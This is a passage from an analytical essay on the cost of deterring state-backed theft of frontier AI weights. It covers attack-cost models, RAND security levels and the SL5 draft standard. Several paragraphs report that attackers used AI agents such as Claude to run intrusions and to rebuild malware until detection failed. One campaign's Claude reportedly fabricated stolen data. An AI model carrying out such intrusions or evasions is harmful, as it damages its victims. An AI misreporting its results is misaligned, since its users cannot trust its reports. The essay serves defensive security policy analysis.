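| Raise the supplier and insider routes to the level of the servers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

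Doubling the strength of the servers adds $500 million to the cost of attacking them but doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest attack. The supplier upgrade does raise it, until attacking through the supplier costs as much as recruiting an insider. Any further money spent on that upgrade alone is wasted.

Because an attacker can choose the cheapest route, security also gets more expensive as it improves. Suppose $1 million of protection adds $10 million to the cost of whichever route it covers. The first $4.5 million, all spent on the supplier, raises the cost of an attack from $5 million to $50 million. Raising it from there to $500 million costs $90 million, because the developer has to strengthen two routes. Each dollar then adds $5 to the attacker's cost instead of $10. Above $500 million, the developer has to strengthen all three routes, and each dollar adds about $3.30.

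If the state would pay at most $400 million for the weights, the developer can deter it by spending about $75 million on the supplier and insider routes and nothing on the servers. But this assumes the developer knows every route. If it has overlooked a fourth route that would cost the state $20 million, the same $75 million raises the cost of the cheapest attack only from $5 million to $20 million, and the state still attacks.

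Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that broke into a system an AI vendor used for evaluations and stole the vendor's access keys. The group then used the same method against about thirty AI companies in about four days. It was trying to use an unreleased Claude model, not steal the weights, and it sought access through the industry's suppliers. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

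*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about substitution using a theoretical model of attack and defence with AI. When the defender gets better at connecting warning signs from different parts of its network, complicated attacks are no longer worthwhile because they leave traces in many places. An attacker with little at stake may then give up. Bono argues that a state with a very large gain would switch to a simpler attack that leaves fewer traces. The defender still benefits, since the simpler attack is less likely to succeed.

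The number of routes also matters in Bono's model if the defender can't connect what it sees on each one. When it divides a fixed monitoring capacity among them, the protection of each route approaches zero as their number grows. If the defender can connect everything, the number of routes no longer affects how much a unit of defence achieves relative to a unit of attack. Bono takes the ability to connect signals as given and doesn't estimate what it costs.

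### How AI changes the attacker's costs

AI mainly reduces the cost of skilled labour, which is probably the largest part of c. In a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. The report describes a lone political activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage group who each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

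AI can also make lost tools cheaper to replace. The Russian group targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software began to detect its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to search around the clock for flaws in network equipment. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month.

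Suppose AI cuts the staff cost in the $10 million example from $4 million to $1 million and halves the cost of replacing tools, bringing the total down to $6 million. A developer that has spent $100 million on protection would then face about 60 attempts instead of 35, and the chance of theft would rise from 51% to 70%. The cost of deterrence would rise from $226 million to about $393 million.

Outside evidence also suggests that attackers are doing more with the same resources. Lee cites a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their number of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware. He also cites a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts in four days. But the number of attacks is a poor measure of the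 number of independent attempts in Ebel and Mitra's model, because a thousand automated scans may all fail for the same reason.

Anthropic reports no costs, selected its most notable cases, and can see only how people use its own models. Most of the victims were probably much easier to attack than a developer guarding frontier weights. The Chinese-speaking operators aimed their AI workflows at organisations around the world, but the only ones they broke into by hand were Chinese. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* discusses an earlier Chinese campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty targets, but only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the stolen data Claude reported was fabricated.

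Bono's model adds a less obvious effect. In it, AI helps an attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does, and it weakens whatever AI defences the defender has deployed, for example by learning to evade them. The second benefit is worth nothing against a defender without such defences, so more defence can make the attacker's AI more valuable. In simplified form, the chance of a breach is

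q₀ · h / [q₀ · h + (1 − q₀) · (1 + D)],

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack and D is the effective amount of defence. Suppose that q₀ is 10%, and that the attacker's AI raises h from 1 to 1.2 and leaves only a quarter of D.

| Defence before the attacker uses AI | Chance of breach without attacker's AI | Chance with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
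| 0 | 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 5.3% | 9.6% | 4.4 points |
| 9 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 2.8 points |
| 19 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 points |

A state that would gain $1 billion from a breach and had to spend $20 million on adopting AI would profit from adopting it against the two middle levels of defence, but not against a defender with no AI defences or one at the highest level. Bono thinks this explains how the AI arms race began, when adoption was expensive. He argues that attackers now adopt AI whatever the defender does, because the fixed cost is close to zero. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, each step up in defence in the table still lowers the chance of a breach. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured how quickly attackers' AI weakens real defences.

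### AI on the defender's side

AI also lowers the cost of defence. Just Security notes that AI can find software flaws before attackers do, and that security firms claim it has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. The benefit depends on organisations adopting these tools, and a wealthy AI developer is better placed to do so than a small hospital. AI may therefore help attackers less against such a developer than it helps attackers in general.

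In Ebel and Mitra's model, AI's effect on the price of deterrence depends on whether it cuts c, the cost of an attempt, faster than d, the cost of a unit of defence. If AI halved c and left d unchanged, the price in the running example would rise from $226 million to about $476 million. If it also halved d, the price would be about $238 million, almost the same as before.

Experts don't agree on which effect is larger. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the research, reports that scholars lean towards thinking cyberspace already favours attackers but have reached no consensus. It collects arguments that AI will help attackers and arguments that it will help defenders, without deciding between them.

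### Punishment and attribution

Punishment affects a state's decision only if the victim's government can work out who was responsible and is willing to act. A government might seize equipment, impose sanctions, expel diplomats or retaliate in kind. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind the Chinese contractor group's scanning platform and relay network. The seizure forced the group's clients to pay again for infrastructure they had treated as a fixed cost, but it came more than eight years after the group began work. If the seizure cost them $20 million and the group had carried out 200 operations by then, the punishment added only $100,000 to the cost of each.

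AI makes attribution harder in some ways. Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, since a lone amateur may now look like a state. Attackers who steal a company's access keys to an AI service also make their activity look like that company's own. But an attacker who uses an American company's model exposes its work to that company. Just Security says the 2025 campaign was discovered because the attackers used a proprietary model, and warns that they could switch to open models that nobody monitors. Lee similarly complains that the developers of Chinese models don't report criminal use.

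The formula for c charges the state a · P for every attempt, but punishment may not work that way. Once a victim has identified a state, further discoveries may add little to the penalty. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and an independent 5% chance of exposing the state, which suffers the penalty P at most once. With y attempts, its expected penalty is

P · [1 − (1 − 0.05)^y].

This is the same expression as the expected gain, with P in place of G, so the threat of punishment has the same effect as subtracting P from the value of the weights. If G is $1 billion and the other costs are $10 million per attempt, the state gives up only when P exceeds about $805 million. A state already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose, so a penalty of that size may be hard to find.

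Uncertainty about who attacked weakens the threat of retaliation further, because punishing the wrong country could be disastrous. Suppose two states might have stolen the weights, forensic evidence points to the guilty one 80% of the time, and the victim's government retaliates when it is at least 75% sure who did it. If both states are equally likely to attack, the government can be 80% sure that the state the evidence points to is guilty, so it retaliates. But if the second state starts committing 70% of such thefts, evidence against the first state makes the government only 63% sure of that state's guilt, so the first state can steal without fear of punishment.

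*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how one attacker's aggression makes the others look less suspicious, which leads them to become more aggressive too. It also shows that improving only the ability to detect attacks, or only the ability to identify attackers, can weaken deterrence. Frontier weights attract several capable governments at once, so a developer's country can't work out how much its threats deter one of them without considering what the others are doing.

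## Whether defence can make theft cost more than a state will pay

A state stops attacking when an attempt's chance of success falls to about c/G, where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the state's gain from success. If the weights become a hundred times more valuable to the state, the developer has to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed to deter it. That could take about twice as much defence or a hundred times as much, depending on how the chance of success responds to added defence.

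### How the price of deterrence grows with value

Ebel and Mitra use two of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the first, s = v^(αz+1), each unit of effort z multiplies the starting chance v by the same factor, v^α, as independent layers of protection would if each stopped the same share of the attempts that reached it. Setting s equal to c/G and solving for z gives the effort needed to deter the state:

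z = (1/α) · [ln(G/c) / ln(1/v) − 1].

The defence needed to deter an attack therefore grows with the logarithm of G. If v is 50% and α is 1, each unit of defence halves the chance that an attack succeeds. The developer then needs about 5.7 units when G/c is 100 and about 12.3 units when G/c is 10,000, which is only 2.2 times as much defence for weights worth a hundred times more.

The other formula is s = v/(αz + 1)^β, where each further unit removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. The effort needed is then

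z = (1/α) · [(vG/c)^(1/β) − 1],

which grows as a power of G. With the same v and α, and β at 1, the developer needs 49 units when G/c is 100 and about 5,000 when it is 10,000, roughly a hundred times as much. If β is 2, the increase is about elevenfold.

In Tullock's ratio contest with m = 1, the attacker's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Deterrence takes G/c units of defence, where G is the value of the weights to the attacker and c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort. Holding the chance of theft at a fixed level also takes defence in proportion to G. A defence of 25 units holds it at 50% when G/c is 100, but 2,500 units are needed when G/c is 10,000. A developer that stayed at 25 units would then face a 95% chance of theft.

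The table gives the units needed for full deterrence. A unit means something different in each formula, so only the growth within a column is meaningful.

| G/c | Each unit halves the risk | Diminishing returns, β = 2 | Diminishing returns, β = 1 | Ratio contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 49 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 21 | 499 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 70 | 4,999 | 10,000 |

The running example, in which a developer's first $25 million halves a 10% chance, has so far used the formula with β = 1. With that value, deterring a state that values the weights at $1 billion costs $226 million, and deterring one that values them at $100 billion costs about $25 billion. If every further $25 million also halved the chance, deterring the same two states would cost $83 million and $249 million.

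These patterns lead to different decisions as models become more valuable. Suppose the developer's loss from a theft always equals the state's gain. If each $25 million halves the chance, deterrence costs 8% of the loss at $1 billion and 0.25% at $100 billion, so it becomes more worthwhile as the loss grows. With β at 1, it costs about a quarter of the loss at either value, so the decision doesn't depend on how valuable the model is.

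The economist Eric Budish has argued that the cost of securing blockchains such as Bitcoin's rises in proportion to the value at stake. An attacker who briefly controls more computing power than the honest participants can reverse recent payments, so the network is safe only if the computing power it pays for around the clock is expensive enough relative to what an attack would gain. On a blockchain, attacker and defender both buy computing power, and whoever has more of it wins.

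Protecting weights resembles this when the two sides compete with similar resources, as when security analysts search a network for intruders who are trying to stay hidden. A locked room is different because its price has no fixed relation to the cost of breaking into it.

The value of a model can also jump suddenly. In late 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A government that thought a stolen model would let it read its rivals' communications might raise its valuation many times over within days. If each layer of defence multiplied the effect of the others, the developer could respond by adding a few more layers.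 If its costs rose in proportion to G, it would immediately need a budget many times larger.

### Which pattern fits real defences

The logarithmic pattern holds only if the layers fail independently. If each layer stopped three attempts in four, an attempt would succeed 0.4% of the time against the four layers of RAND's SL4 and 0.0015% of the time against the eight of SL5. At $10 million per attempt, four layers would deter a state that valued the weights at up to about $2.6 billion, and eight would raise that limit to about $650 billion.

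Now suppose that each attempt also has a 1% chance of finding a weakness that opens every layer at once, such as an administrator's account that controls all of them. Four layers then deter a state that values the weights at up to about $720 million. Eight layers raise that limit to just under $1 billion, and no number of layers can raise it past $1 billion. To deter a state that values the weights more highly, the developer has to find and remove the shared weakness.

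The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It also calls for AI chips that protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the host computer. Existing chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on a protected area of the host's own processor to isolate its memory and to check its code, so a failure there could undermine both protections.

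Software flaws are another likely source of shared weaknesses. In the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, notes that leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines. Whether a developer can ever finish fixing the flaws in so much code depends partly on whether the code keeps changing.

Majumdar and Chavan prove a limit on the chance that an attack survives repeated testing. Suppose that a system has N possible attacks, that each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given one, and that repairs work and last. The chance that any attack remains open after t rounds is then at most N · (1 − ε)^t, a limit that shrinks by a constant factor each round. Bringing it down to δ takes about ln(N/δ)/ε rounds. With 1,000 possible attacks and ε at 5%, about 231 rounds bring the chance down to at most 1%, and 323 rounds bring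 it down to at most 0.01%. This hundredfold improvement takes only 40% more testing because the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The result fails if the system keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can then eventually close each attack and still have some attack open at every moment. If engineers add ten new flaws per round and testing finds each existing flaw with a 5% chance, the number of open flaws settles at about 200. To halve that number, the defender has to double the chance of finding each flaw or halve the rate at which engineers add them, and each further halving requires doing so again. This is the expensive pattern where β is 1.

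Majumdar and Chavan wrote about attacks on AI applications, so applying their result to weight theft is an extrapolation. The extrapolation suggests that defenders could spend modestly to make a small, unchanging system very expensive to attack, but could not do the same for a system that hundreds of engineers modify every day. Thiergart and colleagues divide a lab similarly. The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves" that contain as little software as possible, and experiments would run elsewhere on an isolated network.

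### Measures that make attacks expensive

If a security measure triples the cost of an attempted theft and cuts its chance of success to a third, the weights can be worth about nine times as much to a state before an attempt is worthwhile. The best measures do this at a cost to the developer that barely depends on how much the state wants the weights.

Because the weights are so large, limiting the data that can leave a site makes them harder to steal. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on outgoing traffic from each Weight Enclave, so that the weights can't leave over the network even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Two terabytes of weights would take about six months to leave through a connection of one megabit per second, and about five years at a tenth of that speed.

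If the developer had a 10% chance of noticing the leak each month, the thief would have a 53% chance of finishing unnoticed at the faster speed and a 0.2% chance at the slower one. A thief willing to accept a compressed copy would need less time.

A limit on outgoing data costs little to install, but it also restricts the developer's own use of the model, so it protects an unreleased model better than a popular one. If a popular service produces a trillion tokens a day and each token takes about four bytes of text, four terabytes leave the site daily. A limit that allowed this would also let out the equivalent of the weights in half a day. A model that produced only ten billion tokens a day for the company's own researchers would need a limit of about 40 gigabytes a day, and the weights would take 50 days to get out.

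Requiring two people to authorise access makes it harder for a state to use insiders. Suppose that one employee in twenty would agree to help a foreign service, and that a fifth of those who refuse would report the approach. The service would have about a 21% chance of recruiting one person before anyone reports it, and about a 4% chance of recruiting two. This assumes that the two decide independently and that neither can override the other. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one specially vetted custodian for any operation on the weights, and two authorised people in secure rooms at all times. But they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against a capable state without the government's help.

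Isolated facilities mainly raise c. The draft standard keeps the whole network for developing and running protected models off the internet, inside buildings that follow some of the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms have shielding against stray electronic signals, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. As with Stuxnet, an attacker would need human sources and detailed knowledge of the site. The company spends most of the money when it builds the facility, which can then protect several generations of models.

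Special hardware takes the longest to put in place. Chips with the right features would decrypt the weights only inside the chip and refuse to run any program the developer had not approved. Designing these features takes years, so a developer has to influence chip makers while they are planning their products, and spending more later can't make up for a late start. Thiergart and colleagues also describe an approach that doesn't rely on chip makers, in which chips run only a restricted set of operations that engineers have shown cannot leak data. This could complicate the work of the lab's own engineers.

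How strong these measures must be depends on the kind of operation the state has to mount. The table gives the highest value the weights could have with a state still deterred, using the top budgets from RAND's classes OC4 and OC5.

| Chance that one operation succeeds | Operation costs $10 million (OC4) | Operation costs $1 billion (OC5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $14 million | $1.4 billion |
| 10% | $95 million | $9.5 billion |
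| 1% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

In the earlier distillation example, the state would pay up to $2.5 billion for the weights. To deter it, the developer would have to hold the chance of success to about 0.4% for a standard operation and about 33% for a top-priority one. Stopping two out of three billion-dollar operations would then be enough, which is close to RAND's cautious claim that SL5 could plausibly thwart most of them. The difficulty is making sure that the state has to spend that much. If it finds a cheaper path, the left-hand column applies, and the developer has to stop nearly every attempt.

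### Plans for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The task force wants frontier labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. The draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

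Some of the draft's requirements have no proven solution. A lab has to bring in outside data to train its models, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods cannot reliably detect data that a sophisticated state has tampered with. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. If no one can, training one model across several sites might become impractical, because the sites would have to exchange updates on physical storage.

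Nevo proposes that the White House lead a national programme over the next few years, with defence, energy and intelligence agencies taking part. It would start with small sites that run finished models without training new ones. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow. The government would own these and operate them with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo puts their cost at "tens of billions" of dollars, but does not separate the cost of security from that of the data centres, which the country might have built anyway.

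If such a facility cost $30 billion, lasted ten years and spent a quarter of its budget on security, protection would cost $750 million a year. That is more than three times the cost of deterrence in the running example, but much less than the $10 billion that a country might lose from a single theft.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for data centres that would run trained models at SL5. According to the report, engineers can build them today with proven technology. They would use one-way data links, and mathematical proofs would check the most sensitive components. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the centres unsuitable for general use, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

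### Where the labs stand

In late 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below the level needed against China, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights.

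SL3 should stop attackers who spend up to $1 million. Suppose, as a guess, that a $10 million operation against a lab at that level would succeed half the time. A state willing to pay $2.5 billion for the weights would do best to fund about seven operations. These would cost about $70 million in total, or about 3% of what the state was willing to pay, and would give it a more than 99% chance of getting the weights.

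*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. The company believes that no frontier developer can stop such attackers yet.

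The company also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies and expects attackers to improve faster than defences. It adds that closing legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, as the willingness-to-pay formula predicts.

Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hardware security keys. These overlap with the cheaper measures in the SL5 draft. Anthropic withholds the caveats on six of the ten from the public version of its list, so outsiders, including any state the protections might deter, can't tell how strong they are in practice.

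An incident in April 2026 showed how a supplier can expose a well-guarded company. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. They had access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and rud.is reports that no one reached the weights.

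### Slower development as a cost of security

Much of the cost of stronger security falls outside the security budget. Rosen said that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access could slow the improvement of AI models. In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, she adds that the delay would carry a real economic cost. The draft standard would cause such delay by barring programmers from working interactively inside a Weight Enclave and by requiring every piece of code to be tested and digitally signed before it ran there.

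The developer's total cost is then its spending on protection plus the value of the progress it gives up. Suppose stricter rules slow development by 5%, or 0.6 months a year. If a month of progress is worth $400 million to the lab, the delay costs $240 million a year, slightly more than the $226 million price of deterrence in the running example. If competition raises the value of a month to $2 billion, the delay costs $1.2 billion a year, even though spending on protection stays the same.

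Suppose a race triples the value of the weights to both sides. In the loss-to-gain ratio R = Lc/(Gd), the loss L and the gain G both triple, so their effects cancel out. But if most of d, the unit cost of defence, is the cost of delay, d also roughly triples, and R falls to about a third of its previous value. Deterrence can therefore become harder to justify as theft becomes more harmful.

Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose fewer sales by isolating the model. However, it would lose more research with each month of delay.

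A government might measure the benefits and drawbacks of security rules in months of lead over a rival. Suppose that a country leads its rival by eight months and that a theft would erase the whole lead. Rules that slow its labs by 10% lose 1.2 months a year, so they make up for this delay if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points. The same rules look worse to a lab whose main competitor is in the same city, because it would lose customers immediately if it slowed down.

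Nevo calls this a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily in security falls behind unless the other market leaders do the same. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the labs it covered, but they would still lose time to foreign rivals. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

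Nevo and the task force both propose that a country pay now for buildings, chips and vetting procedures, and accept slower working practices only once a model becomes important enough. The weakness of this plan is that switching over would take six months, which is most of the lead that American labs are thought to have over China, and the weights would be less protected throughout. A state that expected the switch would have good reason to attack before it happened, and an intruder already inside the network might remain there afterwards.

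### The dispute over feasibility

Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against attacks that the most capable states make a top priority. RAND claims that engineers could build SL5 centres now. Both can be true because RAND's centres would give up most of the flexibility that Nevo wants to keep, running a finished model on fixed software for a limited group of users. Neither source suggests that a lab could protect weights this well today while its researchers retrain them and millions of customers use them.

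Confidence in SL5 depends on each layer of defence multiplying the difficulty of theft, which is most plausible when a site is small and rarely changes. It also assumes a limit on what a state will spend. Thiergart and colleagues design for attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, but a state could spend more if it wanted the weights as badly as the CIA wanted the Soviet submarine.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed saw no real defence against a top-priority operation. For weights in daily use, the best argument for their view is that the developer can't remove every weakness its layers of defence share. It has to load the weights onto thousands of chips, update the surrounding software and give some staff access, all of which create new openings. A state that can wait for one of these openings doesn't need to defeat every layer. If the developer can't push the chance of success below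 1%, each attempt is worth at least $100 million to a state that values the weights at $10 billion. That state will pay for repeated $10 million attempts whatever the developer spends on further layers.

If a state has a 10% chance of beating a defence each year, the defence has a 90% chance of holding for one year but only a 59% chance of holding for five. A developer may not need to protect the same weights for five years. Weights worth $2.5 billion to a state when new would be worth about $160 million after two years if their value halved every six months, far too little to justify a billion-dollar operation that takes that long. But if the state will take whatever model the developer has by then, the defences have to hold for as long as the developer stays at the frontier.

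Deterring a less capable state is the easiest goal. In an earlier example, a government had to spend $200 million on building a cyber capability before its first attempt. If it values the weights at $1 billion, it gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls to about 2.3%, whereas an established cyber power continues until the chance falls to 1%. The developer in the running example could deter the weaker state for about $86 million, compared with $226 million for the established power. The saving disappears if the weaker state can hire experienced contractors, or buy the weights from a stronger state that has already stolen them.

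A lab could probably protect an unreleased model from one highly capable state for a limited time by keeping it in a small, isolated facility built before it is needed. The reported position of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that neither could do this now. Releasing the model would mean opening a much larger channel for outgoing data and running the weights at more sites.

Deterring every state indefinitely demands much more. If the layers' protections really multiply, a finite budget could deter even a government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival. In the running example, raising the deterred value from $10 billion to $1 trillion would cost the developer about another $166 million, if each $25 million kept halving the risk. With β at 1, the same increase would cost nearly $250 billion. If the layers shared a weakness that no one had found, no budget would be enough.

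## Attackers who learn and valuations the defender cannot see

The models so far assume that the developer knows what the weights are worth to the state, and that the state knows how likely each attempt is to succeed. But governments don't announce what they would pay for stolen weights, and developers keep most of their defences secret. Attacks can also go on for years, which gives both sides time to learn, and several governments may want the same model.

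### When the developer has to guess the state's gain

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a state values its weights at $1 billion and a 20% chance that it values them at $100 billion. The developer's defences and the state's cost of $10 million per attempt are the same as in the running example.

Deterring a state with the average valuation of $20.8 billion would cost about $5.2 billion, but the developer never faces a state with that valuation. Spending $5.2 billion is far more than the $226 million needed to deter a state that values the weights at $1 billion. A state that values them at $100 billion would still attack, with a 79% chance of success.

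| Developer's spending | Chance of theft if G is $1 billion | Chance of theft if G is $100 billion | Overall chance | Loss plus spending, $1 billion at stake | Loss plus spending, $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99.9% | 92% | $0.92 billion | $9.2 billion |
| $226 million | 0 | 99% | 20% | $0.42 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $5.2 billion (planning for the average) | 0 | 79% | 16% | $5.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
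| $25 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $25 billion | $25 billion |

A lab with $1 billion at stake would make a different mistake if it planned for the average. It would calculate that deterrence costs more than the theft, spend nothing, and deter neither kind of state, although spending $226 million would have cut its overall risk from 92% to 20%. A government with $10 billion at stake would pay the $5.2 billion and waste most of it. Deterring both kinds of state is worthwhile only if a theft would cost the defender more than about $125 billion. A state that values the weights so highly may also plan more harmful uses for them, which would strengthen the case for the larger budget.

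These results depend on the running example's diminishing returns. If each $25 million kept halving the risk, the two prices of deterrence would fall to $83 million and $249 million, as before. The lab with $1 billion at stake should then deter both, because stopping at $83 million would leave it with a total cost of $281 million. A developer should therefore plan for the most motivated state it can plausibly face if each added layer of defence keeps cutting its risk by the same proportion.

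In that case, reliable intelligence about which state it faced would save the lab about $133 million on average, more than half its security budget. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a report on defending against terrorism, mentions an earlier suggestion that intelligence can sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks. A private company can't easily gather intelligence on a foreign government's priorities, so its own government would have to supply it.

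### Several targets and an unknown attacker

Bier's report summarises a model that Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) later published under the same title. A defender protects several targets, and an attacker sees the defences and then chooses one target to attack. The attacker knows what each target is worth to it, while the defender knows only a probability distribution over those values. The attacker picks the target with the highest product of value and chance of success. No finite spending makes a target perfectly safe, and each extra dollar spent on a target achieves less than the one before.

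Strengthening one target pushes the attacker towards the others, so a target can be too secure. Suppose a lab keeps its best model at one site, where attacks succeed 5% of the time, and an older model at another, where attacks succeed 20% of the time. Theft of the best model would cost the lab $10 billion, and theft of the older one $1 billion. The lab thinks the state values the best model between one and ten times as highly as the older one, and considers every ratio in that range equally likely.

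The state attacks the better model if it values it more than four times as highly as the older one, which has a two-thirds chance. The lab's expected loss is $400 million. If the lab could cut the chance that an attack on the older site succeeds from 20% to 10% for free, the state would attack the better model eight times in nine. The expected loss would rise to $456 million, so the lab does better to refuse the improvement. Bier suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks can therefore be a sign of a good defence.

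The model also implies that when several labs each protect themselves without regard to the others, each one gains by pushing the attacker elsewhere. This leads to a race that Bier describes as inefficient, in which the labs together spend more than a single planner would. The race may offset some of the underspending that results when a lab ignores its country's losses, but only if the state would be satisfied with any of several similar AI models.

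As the number of identical targets grows, a single planner eventually does best to defend none of them, because the chance of an attack on any one becomes tiny. A developer of frontier weights has few competitors, so its situation is closer to Bier's case of one or two especially attractive targets, where concentrated protection is worthwhile. The same problem would arise if a developer stored copies of its weights at hundreds of sites.

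Bier and her colleagues also find that the best level of defence can rise and then fall as attacks become more expensive for the attacker. The same happens in the running example. With G and the loss both at $1 billion, the developer should spend nothing if an attempt costs the state $1 million, because deterrence would cost about $2.5 billion. It should spend $226 million if an attempt costs $10 million, but only about $26 million if an attempt costs $50 million. If an attempt costs more than about $105 million, the state would not attack even an unimproved system.

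The attacker in this model makes a single attack and doesn't choose how much effort to put into it. *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) lets the attacker's resources vary as well as its valuations, and specifies when the defender prefers to invest less even though attacks on both targets become more likely to succeed.

### When the state has to guess the strength of the defence

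Suppose the state knows only that half of all labs are strong and half are weak, and that an attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time against a strong lab and 5% of the time against a weak one. If it values each lab's weights at $1 billion, it plans about 23 attempts against any lab it can't classify. It then steals the weights from a weak lab about 70% of the time and from a strong one about 11% of the time.

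Now suppose that strong labs can prove their strength, for example through an auditor the state trusts. An attempt against a strong lab is then worth $5 million and costs $10 million, so the state leaves strong labs alone. It also concludes that every lab without such proof is weak, and makes 32 attempts against each, with an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. Disclosure therefore moves the risk from strong labs to weak ones, while the average chance of theft across both kinds stays at about 40%.

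*Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) finds that well-protected targets can deter attackers who want money by signaling their protection. Their earlier working paper, *Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions*, concludes that well-protected systems have a stronger incentive than poorly protected ones to reveal their security. Both results rely on the attacker having a weaker target to turn to. If a state wants one lab's unreleased model, the lab's signal has to make it give up altogether.

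Revealing a lab's strength can backfire if its defence is good but not good enough. If the state values the weights at $3 billion and can't tell strong labs from weak ones, it plans about 56 attempts and steals from a strong lab about a quarter of the time. If it learns the lab is strong, it plans about 81 attempts and succeeds about a third of the time. The uninformed state stops too early because it sees a good chance that the lab is weak. A lab should therefore advertise its security only if it is confident of being past the threshold for the states it worries about.

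Keeping security levels secret can also protect weak labs when most labs are strong. If s is 0.5% at 95% of labs and 5% at the rest, the average is about 0.7%, and a state that values the weights at $1 billion and cannot tell the labs apart attacks none of them. Mandatory disclosure would then expose the few weak labs without helping the strong ones. A regulator could still collect the same information confidentially and require the weak labs to improve.

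### When protection gives information away

Spending on security can reveal a weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, models a defender who knows how vulnerable its sites are and an attacker who sees only how the defender spends. Spending more on a vulnerable site reduces the loss if the attacker strikes there, but it may also reveal where to strike. Powell finds that secrecy usually matters more when an extra dollar buys no more protection at a weak site than at a strong one, so the defender spends the same way whatever the weaknesses are. If an extra dollar does more good at weak sites, protecting them may be worth the risk of revealing them.

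For an AI developer, this is a reason to review every supplier on a fixed schedule instead of sending a visible team to whichever one has just proved unsafe. The argument applies mainly to measures that outsiders can observe, such as construction, recruitment and public contracts, because a state learns nothing from a software update it can't see.

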